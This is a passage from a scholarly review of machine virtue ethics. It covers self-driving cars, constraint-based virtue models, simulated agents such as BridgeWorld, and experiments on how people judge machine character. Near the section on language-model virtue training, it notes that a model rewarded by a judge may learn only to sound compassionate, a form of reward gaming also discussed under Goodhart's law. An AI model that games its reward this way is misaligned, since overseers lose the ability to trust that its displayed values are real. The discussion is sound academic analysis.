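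*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) says that self-driving cars are not moral agents in the human sense but have "functional analogs" of intention and character in their goals and driving styles. It suggests that developers may need to program proxies for character, such as courtesy at intersections, because character strongly affects how people judge drivers. In one of the paper's studies, 457 professional ethicists rated human drivers' conduct on a ten-point scale. Good character raised the ratings by 2.39 points and avoiding a collision by 1.05, while obeying the traffic rules made no reliable difference overall. The group's earlier test of the model in traffic, *Morality on the road*, had predicted that deeds would matter most.

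The size of the effect is weak evidence about driving style, though. In one scenario, a mother hurrying her child to school was either caring or abusive, and anyone would think badly of the abusive mother however well she drove. A car has no private life for observers to judge. Cecchini and colleagues themselves recommend subtler tests that vary the style of driving, and they leave turning the model into an algorithm for cars to future research. Programming proxies because observers respond to them is also risky, since a car that yields graciously at every junction may seem kind and still pass vans too fast.

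### Training as habituation

Kulicki, Musielewicz and Trypuz argued in a 2019 preprint, summarised by Gibea and Uszkai, that a car might acquire virtues in training. Most autonomous cars rely on machine learning. On their account, a car that learns when to brake, accelerate or change lanes is getting a form of exercise, much like the habituation through which Aristotle thought people become virtuous. The virtue would be the pattern of driving that the training produces.

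The comparison has some merit. Love of All Wisdom points out that trained systems, like people, can respond to new situations by generalising from examples, whereas traditional programs do not. A network that has learned from thousands of drivers passing vans, bus stops and skips might therefore slow for a hedge, which a rule about parked vehicles would not cover.

Practice alone can produce a bad driver as easily as a good one. Aristotle says that people become both good and bad lyre players by playing the lyre, which is why they need teachers. A network trained on people who race past vans has had as much practice as one trained on people who slow down. The difference between virtue and vice must therefore come from the choice of examples or from the reward.

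*The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) argues that reinforcement learning suits virtue ethics because a machine, like a person, improves through training, and that the reward function can represent a virtue. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek reply in *Virtue ethics in autonomous agents* (2024) that nobody has explained how to write a virtue as a reward function. They add that even with such a function, engineers could not be sure that an opaque network had learned the right thing, since a system can get good results for the wrong reasons.

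Using rewards to teach a car to slow down near a van would be hard. Suppose engineers reward the car for each van it passes without hitting anyone, and one van in a thousand hides a child who runs out. A car that never slows earns the reward at 999 vans out of 1,000. It will learn to slow only if the penalty for hitting the child is very large and the training includes enough vans for a child to appear. The engineers could reward slowing directly, but then they would have to decide where slowing is appropriate, which is what they hoped the car would learn.

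Wapniarski, in *Aristotelian Virtue Ethics as an Impasse-Resolver for the Discussion Surrounding Autonomous Vehicles*, takes the emphasis on learning further. He argues that the most ethical stance is to keep improving the driving algorithm so that accidents become rarer, and that moral dilemmas do not arise once attention moves to improvement. This is sound advice for a manufacturer, but a car that keeps improving may still meet a dilemma and have to act. "Better" also needs a measure, which for Wapniarski is the risk of accidents, so the virtue consists of reducing that risk. Constant updates are also hard to reconcile with Aristotle's demand for a firm character, although a person's character can deepen with experience without becoming a different one.

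### Virtue as a set of minimum levels

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek want people to declare the virtues in advance rather than have the car learn them, because they think the machine should follow human morality instead of working out its own. Learning systems can still find the available options, predict their results and evaluate them, but the component that makes the ethical decision uses explicit knowledge that anyone can inspect.

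In their model, a value is an abstract standard, such as safety, that an option can promote to a greater or lesser extent. They define a virtue as the minimal extents to which an option should promote a given set of values. Write v(x) for the extent to which option x promotes value v, and min(v) for the minimum that the virtue sets for v. Then:

x satisfies the virtue if and only if v(x) ≥ min(v) for every value v in the set.

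If the car has several virtues, an option is moral only if it satisfies all of them. The software evaluates each option as a whole, including the action, its results and the circumstances. It discards the options that fail, which Zurek and Stachura-Zurek call "no-go zones". It then takes the remaining option it prefers most, provided it also prefers that option to leaving things as they are. Their definition does not include a method for ranking the options that pass.

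Suppose the virtue is considerate driving, with minimums of 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for progress and 0.6 for consideration. All figures here are invented.

| Option at the van | Safety | Progress | Consideration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.4 | fails on safety and consideration |
| Slow down | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.7 | passes |
| Stop | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | fails on progress and consideration |

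Stopping is the safest option but gets the passenger nowhere and holds up everyone behind. Only slowing passes, so the car slows.

A planner that added up the scores would also slow, since slowing totals 2.15, keeping speed 1.85 and stopping 1.5. But the two designs can lead to different choices when the weights change. If progress counts triple, the sums become 3.35 for slowing and 3.65 for keeping speed, so the planner keeps its speed. With minimum scores, no amount of progress can make up for a safety score of 0.55. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek consider this the main advantage over a rival proposal by Trevor Bench-Capon, who treats a virtue as an ordering of values. A car that follows a strict ordering stops beside the van and stays there if safety is at the top, and keeps its speed if progress is.

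The minimums also indirectly capture part of Aristotle's mean. A minimum can only rule out too little of something, so this model has no such thing as too much safety. Excessive caution still fails because it leaves too little progress. This works only if the model includes the value that the excess damages, and if it left out progress and consideration, stopping would count as the most virtuous action.

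If the minimum for progress is raised to 0.65, slowing fails by 0.05, the other two options fail as before, and nothing passes. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek leave this case to other procedures. They say that having only bad options is not a problem special to virtue ethics, and that one could add a principle of the lesser evil. One natural way to do that is to add up how far each option falls short. Keeping speed falls short by 0.25 on safety and 0.2 on consideration, 0.45 in all. Stopping falls short by 0.7 and slowing by 0.05, so the car slows. This seems right, but the car is now minimising a cost function, just as Thornton's does when it can't avoid crossing a double yellow line.

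Zurek and Stachura-Zurek represent virtue with minimums, such as a requirement that safety be at least 0.8. Mathematically, this is a constraint, which the Stanford group used to represent duties. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek acknowledge that their model borrows from other ethical theories, and they don't claim that it makes the car a moral agent. Their minimums differ from ordinary traffic rules mainly in that they apply to values, whereas a rule forbids a particular action, such as passing a parked vehicle at more than 10 mph. The minimums can therefore rule out keeping speed near a hedge and permit it on an empty industrial estate at three in the morning, without anyone having listed either place.

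They can do so only if the scores are right, and assigning the scores is most of the difficulty. Someone or something has to look at a street and work out that keeping speed there rates 0.4 for consideration. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek identify practical wisdom with the reasoning mechanism, but comparing 0.4 with 0.6 is simple arithmetic. Aristotle's practically wise person is good at the earlier step of seeing what the van might hide and what that calls for. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek themselves say that the main challenge is evaluating the options, not reasoning about them afterwards, and they leave open whether a mechanism that could do this is feasible.

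The minimums are still useful because regulators could read them before the car goes on the road and know that it will not trade a child's safety for a quicker journey, provided at least one option meets the minimums and the scores are accurate. A network trained on good drivers gives no such assurance, and a single weighted sum gives it only for the weights in use. The car would also have a stable tendency to reject certain options, however well they scored otherwise. If the scoring worked across many kinds of street, that tendency would be a fair candidate for a functional virtue, although a strict enough safety regulator might have asked for the same thing without any theory of virtue.

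### Functional driving phronesis

Gibea and Uszkai focus on judging what a particular situation calls for, a step that the minimums presuppose. They define functional driving phronesis as an autonomous system's ability to be action-oriented and to make context-dependent driving decisions using knowledge gained from experience. This ability should let the car work out what is permissible in a given place, how, and when.

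Gibea and Uszkai propose building each car as a "digital duplicate" of a driver. The term normally refers to an AI system that partially recreates a real person, but here the original is an idealised version of the median driver in a particular city, since the problems of coordinating with other traffic are mostly local. A car in Cairo would therefore be trained differently from one in New York. People who prepare the training data would pick out and label examples of wise driving, and the car would learn from those. Gibea and Uszkai present this as a supplement to imitation learning, which copies human drivers without an ethical account of which ones deserve copying.

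One of their cases is a junction in Bucharest where two of the three approach lanes are for turning right, so drivers going straight on or left have to use the third. At rush hour a queue builds up, and drivers waiting to squeeze into the third lane block the second. Further along, extra lanes open up, but a painted island separates them from the approaching traffic. Local drivers have an understanding that those in the third lane will drive over the island into the new lanes early, which makes room for others to move across behind them. Gibea and Uszkai think that this frees up a lane without putting anyone in danger. A second painted island, closer to the junction, is dangerous to cross, and wise drivers keep off it.

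A car that treats road markings as strict constraints would wait in the queue. One that only penalizes crossing them would cross the first island when the queue got long enough, but would also cross the second unless it could estimate the danger there. An imitation policy might pick up the local habit without learning why the first island is safe. A wise driver knows that the first island is safe to cross and the second is dangerous, and that a stranger who waits in the queue is unfamiliar with the place, not stupid.

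It is less clear how the software would come to know this. Gibea and Uszkai describe the target and a way of labelling data, but they do not propose a new kind of planner and have not trained a car. Their proposal would change how cars behave, because a network trained on selected drivers will differ from one trained on all drivers. But the people who apply the labels would judge which drivers to select, just as Thornton chose the weights and whoever declares the minimums decides what they are.

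They agree with Constantinescu and Crisp that even a successful car would not be virtuous and could only behave as if it were. They say that requiring more would be too high a standard. In the terms used earlier, they are claiming functional virtue for the car.

The car may learn bad habits because they are common. In another Bucharest case, drivers in one lane used to cut across the front of a queue in the next, and no rule gave either lane priority. More scrupulous drivers saw this as free-riding and sometimes blocked them. Gibea and Uszkai think the manoeuvre may have improved the flow of traffic for everyone, and the authorities eventually put up a barrier that let those drivers through. But other habits can be worse than the drivers who share them realise. If nine drivers in ten pass parked vans without slowing, a car that copies the median driver will do the same.

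Gibea and Uszkai anticipate the objection and give three replies. They propose to copy virtuous driving rather than common driving. They say the engineers should consult everyone with a stake in the traffic, including pedestrians and cyclists. They also limit the proposal to some traffic problems within a particular institutional setting.

The reply that the car should copy only virtuous drivers is correct but not much help, because a person needs some practical wisdom to tell which drivers have it. Nearly everything in the phrase "idealised median driver" depends on "idealised", which at the van would mean discarding the nine drivers and keeping the tenth. Consulting the people affected is more useful, because the drivers who cross the island gain from doing so and are poorly placed to notice who doesn't. A cyclist who uses the painted area as a refuge might disagree with them about crossing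 it, and the parents on the street with the van might also disagree with the drivers there.

Limiting the proposal to coordination problems protects it from some of the objection, but may also limit what a car learns. Gibea and Uszkai call both of their Bucharest cases "non-moral dilemmas". The drivers at the island are working out how to share space, and almost everybody wants the same thing. Aristotle would call their skill cleverness unless it served a good end. The driver at the van gains nothing from slowing, and the person she slows for may not exist. After years of training in Bucharest, a car could be very good at the first kind of problem and have learned nothing about the second.

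Engineers could test how much a car trained this way has learned. They could take one that crosses the safe island at rush hour to a closed course with the same markings, then put a broken-down moped or a cyclist waiting to cross on the island. If the car still drives across the island, it has learned only a local route. If it waits, and also keeps off the dangerous island even when other cars cross, it has learned something about when the route is safe. As a further test, they could park a van beside the queue.

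## Simulated agents that learn virtues

If the car on the closed course waited for the moped, it would act on a disposition that no engineer had written. A learned disposition looks more like a virtue than a hand-written rule does, because Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice. But engineers still decide what a machine can learn and what counts as doing well, so a learned disposition may owe nearly as much to them as a hand-written rule does.

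Between 2017 and 2022, several researchers designed agents that would learn virtues, and a few built them as simulations far simpler than a street. These systems are tiny by 2026 standards, so it is easy to see what the agents learned and what the designer had decided in advance.

### Virtues as trainable parts

Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, published one of the most detailed designs. He did not try to give a machine a human understanding of courage. Instead, he asked what courage does for a person and looked for a component that could do the same job. His agent repeats this cycle:

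1. An input network classifies the situation and sends it to the virtue it calls for. A cry for help, for example, goes to courage.
2. The virtue, itself a small neural network, selects an action. The simplest version is a single artificial neuron, which multiplies the input by a weight and gives one of two answers depending on whether the result passes a threshold.
3. The agent acts, and an outcome network classifies the result.
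4. A reward system checks the result against the agent's "e-type", the kind of good it is meant to pursue. It then raises or lowers the agent's "e-value", a running score of how much of that good it has obtained.
5. If the score rose, a learning system makes the virtue more likely to select the same action next time. If the score fell, it makes that action less likely.

The "e" stands for *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing. Stenseke calls the last step "phronetic" because he takes practical wisdom to mean, broadly, learning from experience. Aristotle meant much more by the term, including the ability to see what a situation calls for, which the input network handles in this design.

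In 2021, Stenseke wrote that no AI system could understand rich contexts. That is out of date, since current models can explain what a parked van outside a school might hide. But learning from results is still a problem for a car, because most vans hide nobody, so the car would learn that caution wastes time.

### BridgeWorld

Stenseke (2022) tested a simplified version of the design in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone ends up worse off because each pursues their own interest. The simulated world, BridgeWorld, has 100 agents living on a central island without food. Food grows on one of four surrounding islands, and its location changes every four cycles. In each cycle, every agent crosses a bridge to one of the islands, collects food if it chose the right one, returns and eats. Agents fall into the water on one crossing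 in ten, and an agent that runs out of food starves.

Each agent has three virtues, honesty, generosity and courage, which are numbers between −1 and +1 that start at random. An agent with honesty above zero tells others where the food is, and one below zero lies. An agent with generosity above zero gives food to anyone who begs, and one below zero refuses. When an agent falls into the stream, the stream has a level, also between −1 and +1, and another agent attempts a rescue only if its courage is higher than that level. The higher the level, the more likely the rescue is to fail, and a failed rescue drowns both agents.

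These rules determine how much courage is best. Suppose 100 agents fall in, somebody else is always on the same bridge, and every stream level is equally likely. If nobody ever helps, 100 drown. If somebody always helps, half the attempts fail and each failure kills two agents, so 100 drown again. If agents help only when the stream level is below zero, the 50 whose calls they ignore drown. Three quarters of their 50 attempts succeed, and the failures kill 25 more, for a total of 75. Cowardice and recklessness are equally deadly here, and the mean lies halfway between them. Stenseke didn't program the agents to find this mean, but it exists because of the rules he chose for their world.

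Stenseke compared three kinds of agents that learn from reward. Whenever one of these agents responds to a request, the virtue involved moves up or down by 0.1, depending on the reward. Selfish agents gain when they ignore a beggar or a call for help, and lose when they help. Praise-and-blame agents gain when others praise them for telling the truth, sharing or attempting a rescue, and lose when others blame them. The third kind combines selfish and selfless aims. Agents in another group don't learn from reward. In all the groups, new agents replace the dead, and most inherit the average of two living agents' virtues.

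Stenseke also ran each kind of reward with moral exemplars. An agent meets another at random, and if the other has the same e-type and a higher score, the agent copies its virtues. The table gives average deaths per cycle over ten runs of 1,000 cycles. (Stenseke divides these figures by five.)

| What raises the agents' score | Deaths per cycle | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 12.3 | not run |
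| Their own advantage | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise, and avoiding blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish and selfless aims together | 9.2 | 9.0 |

The group that learned from praise had only about 1.2 fewer deaths per cycle than the group without learning, a difference smaller than the typical variation between runs in the latter group. Stenseke explains that praise encouraged reckless rescues and giving food away. The islanders praise a rescuer no matter how dangerous the stream is, so nothing stops courage from rising past the mean.

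An "exemplar" in BridgeWorld is an agent with a high score, so copying one helps only if the score rewards the right behavior. Exemplars helped only the hybrid agents and made the selfish ones much worse. One likely reason is that the selfish reward takes no account of honesty. If the highest scorer is a liar, other agents copy its lying too, and soon nobody can find the food.

The simulation shows that agents can learn a useful numerical level of courage without anyone entering it, but they learn only that number. Stenseke chose the three virtues, the situations each would govern and the two possible responses. If an agent found another trapped under a fallen tree, its courage would have no effect, because nothing in the simulation connects courage to trees. Similarly, a car that learned only how far to slow down for vans would not apply what it had learned at a hedge.

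### Learning from those one admires

Stenseke's exemplars need a score to identify them. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, used admiration instead. They followed Linda Zagzebski's exemplarist theory, according to which people learn what "honesty" means much as they learn what "water" means, by picking out examples rather than by mastering a definition. They wrote the theory in a formal logic that can represent what an agent believes and when. Its main definitions are roughly these:

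- **Admiration.** One agent admires another's action if it is pleased and believes that the other agent performed the action and that the action's total utility was above zero. To find the total, the logic takes each later moment up to some horizon, adds the value of the states the action started and subtracts the value of those it ended.
- **Exemplar.** An agent becomes an exemplar for a learner once the learner has admired its actions a set number of times.
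- **Trait.** A trait is a kind of situation paired with a kind of action. An agent has the trait if it has acted that way in enough situations, and the kind of situation is whatever they have in common.
- **Learning a trait.** If the learner believes that an exemplar has a trait, it adopts the trait and from then on performs the action whenever the situation arises.

In the demonstration, a seller in a marketplace correctly describes one item as new and another as old. A second agent, which already treats the seller as an exemplar, observes this and also answers truthfully when asked about a third item. The program took 3.6 seconds to compute this result.

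Unlike a network that needs thousands of recordings, this learner can manage with two or three examples, and anyone can read what it has learned. If it observes an admired driver slowing for a parked van and then for a parked lorry, it will generalise to slowing for parked vehicles. If the driver also slows for a hedge, it can widen the trait to slowing for anything that blocks the view. But the logic has no rule for when to stop generalising. An agent that has observed honesty towards Jack and Jill will be honest with everyone, so it would tell a burglar where the spare key is.

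The definition of admiration is also a poor fit for prudence. If there was no child behind the van, slowing down only caused a delay, so its total utility was negative and the learner has no reason to admire it. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for uncertainty, and they leave open where the utilities come from. Stenseke objects that defining admiration by utility makes the model consequentialist rather than virtue-ethical.

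*The Virtuous Machine* proposes to infer the exemplar's values from their conduct through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what someone does and estimates the reward function that best explains it. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the machine on that estimate. Berberich and Diepold consider Plutarch's biographies and religious texts as sources of exemplary conduct, but think these contain too little material and describe situations too unlike ours. They suggest a modern "Plutarch", made by recording many people's responses to standard situations. They expect people to behave better than usual when they know they are being recorded.

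That may produce better data, but it is an odd source of virtue, since people who act well because someone is watching resemble the truck that keeps its distance for fear of punishment. Inferring values from conduct is also uncertain. A driver who slows to look for a house number and one who slows in case a child is nearby leave the same recording, so a program could mistake one aim for the other. More recordings would help, because on a street where both drivers know the house numbers, only the one watching for children would still slow down.

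Berberich and Diepold set aside whether a machine can have true morality. They propose a "moral Turing test", in which a machine counts as moral for practical purposes if an interaction partner can't tell its moral behaviour from a human's. This is the wrong standard for driving, because most people sometimes pass a van too fast, and a car that never did might fail the test by being too careful.

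### Evolved networks

In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean combined neural networks with evolutionary computation, in which a program produces many variants of a network, keeps the ones that perform best, and varies those to make the next generation. Their agent learns moral patterns from data about human conduct instead of following rules. In a related paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, the agent learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral, and is supposed to predict behaviour consistent with its training in new cases.

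They call the theory behind this "moral dispositional functionalism". On this view, an internal state is moral because of how it depends on the agent's inputs, earlier outputs and other moral states, and how it affects what the agent does. A network could therefore have a virtue such as courage without containing any part labelled "courage". In this respect, it would be more like a person than an islander in BridgeWorld is.

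Stenseke shares the functionalism but thinks the project is infeasible. If evolution can change a network's connections, its weights and the way it learns, the search space is infinite, and nothing guarantees that the search will find a morally excellent agent. He also points out that the published experiment was only partial, since its networks just learned to detect irregularities in moral data. Being able to sort actions into right and wrong doesn't make an agent act well, because a network could label "passing a school at 40 mph" as wrong every time without being connected to a car's brakes.

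### Whose good does the score measure?

In all these designs, somebody other than the agent supplies the measure of how well it has done. This is Ohlhorst's main criticism of BridgeWorld. A eudaimonist virtue helps its possessor flourish, but Stenseke's agents maximise an "externally imposed" score. Ohlhorst therefore classifies the model as Platonist, because its virtues serve a good outside the agent. He adds that such scores often fail to capture the value they stand for, a problem known as Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

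In BridgeWorld, a good life consists of eating and not drowning, yet neither a praise-seeking agent's score nor a selfish agent's score measures how well its own life goes. The praise-seeking agent raises its score with every attempted rescue, but as its courage approaches +1, about half of those attempts kill it. Its score is also a poor measure of lives saved, because it counts attempts. The selfish agent raises its score each time it ignores a drowning neighbour, but nobody in its population will rescue it when it falls in.

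Stenseke replies that eudaimonia is a functional placeholder that gives the agent a direction in which to develop, and that designers can fill in different goods for a care robot and a car. He also thinks it would be risky to let machines define their own ends. For now, he prefers agents that serve human ends, provided that they do not suffer and that nobody violates their moral autonomy. He rejects the further charge that his model is just consequentialism with learning added, arguing that outcomes guide the training but character produces the action. An agent with courage of 0.4 that hears a cry from a stream at 0.2 attempts the rescue without adding up the consequences.

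Ohlhorst accepts that the model captures something of the eudaimonist idea, since acting well brings the agent a reward, which strengthens its tendency to act well. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call that reward flourishing. Stenseke's reply seems sufficient for functional virtue, because a disposition can guide conduct no matter who chose the reward that shaped it. But the reply doesn't show that anything goes well or badly for the agent.

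Whether the agent can question its goal matters more than where the goal came from, as with the driver who got her concern for children from her mother. Stenseke describes a woman named Ewa who pursues fame and fortune until a wise elder convinces her that she is neglecting love and friendship. She then changes her idea of a good life and cultivates different virtues. An islander's e-type never changes. The ability to change it would best answer Ohlhorst's objection, but Stenseke advises caution about building agents with that ability, because they might come to value things that people do not.

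In BridgeWorld, Stenseke is in Ewa's position. He compared the three conceptions of a good life and could see that the hybrid led to the fewest deaths, but the agents had no access to the death rate.

### Reward and habituation compared

Training in BridgeWorld begins much like habituation, with a learner that can change but has no settled character. An islander first shares food because its random starting value happens to be above zero, and the beggar praises it, as parents praise a child who shares her toys before she understands why. Repetition then strengthens the tendency to share in both the child and the islander.

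The parallel with habituation fails when agents copy an exemplar, because habituation requires practice. An islander with courage of −0.8 can meet a higher scorer and leave with courage of 0.1 without having attempted a rescue.

In the next stage of habituation, the child comes to enjoy sharing, and praise matters less. In a praise-and-blame agent, nothing replaces the praise. If the islanders began to blame rescuers, ten blamed attempts would lower an agent's courage from 1 to 0. A brave woman who moved to a town that mocked rescuers might be lonely, but she would still go into the water. Stenseke could make the agent equally firm by switching off its learning, but then it could not learn from a good reason either.

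Finally, Aristotle's learner comes to understand what each situation requires. Groff and Symons would deny that any amount of such training could bring an agent to this stage. BridgeWorld can't show whether they are right, because every situation in it is already matched to a single virtue. Stenseke says he ignores conflicts between virtues, such as when honesty would mean telling a painful truth and compassion would mean staying silent. In his earlier design, he suggested acting on the stronger virtue, ranking the virtues in advance, or training the input network to choose. The first two would produce a decision without any judgement about the case.

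In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) also think habituation is not enough for virtue, which requires deliberate choice for the right reason. They also worry that a network trained on care workers' conduct may act inconsistently, even in cases it has seen. So they set their robot's character by hand. In their simulation, an elderly resident acknowledges a reminder to take medicine but doesn't take it, and the robot can report this, record it or remind the resident again. Its character consists of settings for how much it favours the resident's wellbeing, how much it favours their autonomy, and how much risk it accepts. It may break a rule only if doing so fits those settings and agrees with a library of cases judged by an experienced care practitioner. This makes the robot more predictable than a trained network, but someone has to choose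 the settings for each home.

In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) also propose agents that learn, but they separate an agent's character from its score. They propose training agents in role-playing games such as *Papers, Please*, in which a border officer has to feed a family on a salary that depends on correct decisions, and can also take bribes. The game's rewards would stay the same, so the agent would still pursue its salary, but the designers would add a preference for certain ways of acting, such as honesty, to its learning objective. The preference would still come from outside the agent, but the agent could act honestly even when this lowered its score, which no agent in BridgeWorld can learn to do.

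### Virtue training for language models

More recent work has moved beyond small simulations. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) presents his virtue-based framework alongside later work on the problems of using ethical theories to design machines. *EudAImonia* draws on the Christian virtue tradition and proposes training large language models through reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model evaluates another's answers and its evaluations serve as the reward. Anthropic's training of Claude also aims to instil dispositions.

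A language model draws on far more than three numbers. It can recognise that a situation calls for courage even if nobody listed that situation, and it can discuss whether the values it learned are good ones, as Ewa did with the elder. But the objection about the score still applies, because a model that learns to please a judge may learn only to sound compassionate if the judge can't tell that from real compassion.

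The judge can, however, consider what the agent knew at the time, unlike the islanders, who praised every rescuer whatever the risk. Engineers could show the judge a recording of a car approaching the parked van and stop it before it shows whether a child is there. The judge could then reward the car for slowing down whenever the risk justified it, even when the street turned out to be empty.

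## Experiments on how people judge a machine's character

A person who watched the same recording might also reward the car for slowing, but she might judge it differently from a human driver who did the same. Psychologists test this by describing one act to different groups of people and changing only who performs it, so any difference in the groups' ratings comes from what people think about machines.

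These experiments can show when people apply virtue words to machines, and how seeing a mind in a machine affects trust and blame. They can't show whether a machine really has a virtue, since in most of them participants only read a paragraph about a machine.

### The same act by a person and by a program

In *Artificial Virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) wrote 15 short scenarios about an agent called JD, three for each of five areas of virtue: truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. JD is either an AI or a person, and behaves either well or badly. In one scenario about truth, JD assesses cars at a repair shop and either reports only the necessary repairs or invents some and exaggerates the rest. In one about wealth, JD handles a company's accounts and either gives a surplus to charity or moves it into private accounts. Participants judged how virtuous or vicious JD was.

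Participants ascribed character to the AI, but more weakly than to a human. They judged the honest program less honest than the honest mechanic, and the dishonest program less dishonest than the dishonest mechanic.

Some of the difference may come from the scenarios. A police commander who orders an immediate raid on a gunman risks his life, but it is less clear what a "mobile AI command bot" risks. People might hesitate to call the bot brave because it seems to have nothing to lose, rather than because it is a machine. It is also hard to imagine what a program would want with a private account. The repair shop is a fairer comparison, since a program that invents faults cheats customers just as a mechanic would.

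The same team looked for the cause of the difference in two further experiments, with 613 and 584 people (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021, *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?*). They drew on research that distinguishes two capacities people perceive in minds, "agency", the capacity to plan and act, and "experience", the capacity to feel. Agency in this sense is not moral agency, since a chess program can plan. Participants again gave the AI weaker ratings for virtue and vice. Perceived agency and perceived experience each statistically explained part of the difference, and experience explained more.

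So people who doubt a program's character also tend to doubt that it feels anything, much as one would expect from Aristotle's account of virtue. This doesn't show that the doubt about feeling comes first. The researchers decided who read about an AI, but not how much feeling each reader perceived in it, and someone who already thinks a program is honest may be more willing to believe it has feelings. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) avoided this problem by varying how much agency and experience a machine seemed to have. It found that perceiving a mind in a machine can bring people's judgments of it closer to their judgments of humans.

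People may blame a machine more than a human for the same choice, even if they see less vice in the machine. In one experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 195 students read about a runaway trolley and either a railway worker or an AI program that could divert it, killing one person to save five. On a 100-point scale, they gave the program 44 points of blame and the worker 32, and it made no difference whether the trolley was diverted. In another experiment, the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge, and the students judged the program and the human similarly.

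How much people blame an agent for an act is therefore a poor guide to the character they attribute to it. The students may have objected to a program making the decision at all, which is a criticism of whoever gave it that job.

People's usual preference for humans can reverse when they don't know an AI is involved. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described a study in which participants compared pairs of moral explanations without knowing that an AI had written one of each pair. They rated the AI's explanations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style. Undergraduates wrote the human explanations and ChatGPT-4 wrote the others, and ChatGPT-4's prose is more polished than that of most undergraduates.

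### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features to them. A third group had the same self-driving car, but it was given the name Iris and a female gender, and a recorded human voice explained its features using nearly the same script the experimenter used.

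The table gives the differences between groups as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Unnamed self-driving car compared with ordinary car | Iris compared with unnamed self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | 1.44 higher | 0.65 higher |
| Overall trust | 0.93 higher | 0.48 higher |
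| Blame after a crash | 1.29 higher | 0.44 lower |

The name, gender and voice did not improve the car's driving, so people trusted Iris more without having better grounds to.

The measure of "perceived mind" here is fairly narrow. Participants rated how smart the car seemed, how well it could feel its surroundings, and how well it could anticipate events and plan a route, but not whether it cared about anyone. Someone could give Iris full marks on all four ratings and mean only that the car had good sensors and software.

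The difference in how much participants said they trusted Iris and the unnamed car was too small to be statistically reliable. Their reactions to the crash, which the researchers measured from their heart rates and how startled they looked on video, differed more clearly. A voice may calm passengers without changing what they would say about the car.

Waytz and colleagues made the crash clearly the fault of another driver, who pulled out and hit the participant's car. They suggest that a competent driver looks less responsible for such an accident. The result may not hold when the car is at fault. If Iris had passed the van at full speed and hit a child, people might have blamed her more because she seemed able to foresee the danger. The study also combined blame for the car, its designers and its manufacturer into one score, so it doesn't show which of them people excused.

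In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people who read about a more intelligent AI expected it to be more moral and trusted it more, but they also thought it was more dangerous. They still did not expect it to be more moral than the average human.

### A driver on a cliff road

In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) compared an experienced driver with an equally skilled automated system. In one of their two online experiments, 269 people in China read that another vehicle had hit a car on a cliff road and sent it out of control. The car could stay in its lane and kill two pedestrians, or swerve off the cliff and kill the driver.

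After learning what happened, participants rated from 1 to 5 the moral agency of whoever had made the decision. Dong and colleagues define moral agency as the capacity to understand moral norms, act on them and take responsibility.

| Decision-maker | Stays in lane, two pedestrians die | Goes off the cliff, driver dies |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 2.68 | 4.34 |
| Automated system | 2.80 | 3.30 |

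If the ratings measured only a capacity, the decision should have made little difference to them. A driver who understands right and wrong and saves himself at the expense of two others is still a moral agent, or nobody could blame him. Participants seem to have used the scale partly to grade conduct, so a high score may show only that people liked what the car did, rather than that they considered it a moral agent.

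The human and the machine also made different sacrifices by going off the cliff, since Mr. Y gave up his own life and the system gave up somebody else's. In the other experiment, with 254 participants, the choice was between one pedestrian and two, and nobody could sacrifice themselves. The human still scored higher, but only by 3.37 to 3.01.

The "moral emotions" in the study's title are the participants' own. Participants reported more anger, contempt and disgust, and less sympathy, when the system went off the cliff than when Mr. Y did. When the system stayed in its lane and saved the driver, they felt more gratitude and less anger towards it than they did towards Mr. Y for saving himself. So people direct moral emotions at an automated car, but this is not evidence that they think the car has any.

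Participants also rated how acceptable each decision-maker was, before and after learning the outcome. On the cliff road, they rated the human 4.00 and the car 2.27 beforehand, and 3.50 and 2.65 afterwards. The difference fell by about half once people had some conduct to judge. It might fall further if they could observe a car for months, but this experiment described only one crash.

### Cars that think and cars that feel

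People also treat a car differently depending on the mind they think it has. In *Humanization or Intellectualization?*, Yu, Qu and Ge (2026) asked 347 Chinese drivers to imagine sharing the road with cars driven by two robots. One robot, ZX-21, had a good memory, self-control and moral judgement. The other, Q, could feel pride, fear, happiness, pain and hunger. The drivers then read 18 scenarios in which the cars drove badly, for example by constantly braking and accelerating in front of them.

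Participants were harder on ZX-21 than on Q. In the scenarios about angry driving, their tendency to honk or flash their headlights averaged 3.43 out of 5 for ZX-21 and 3.05 for Q. Their anger averaged 3.75 for ZX-21 and 3.25 for Q. They were also more willing to excuse bad behaviour towards ZX-21, which psychologists call moral disengagement. For instance, a driver might tell himself that cutting in front of an automated car is harmless because it has extra safety features.

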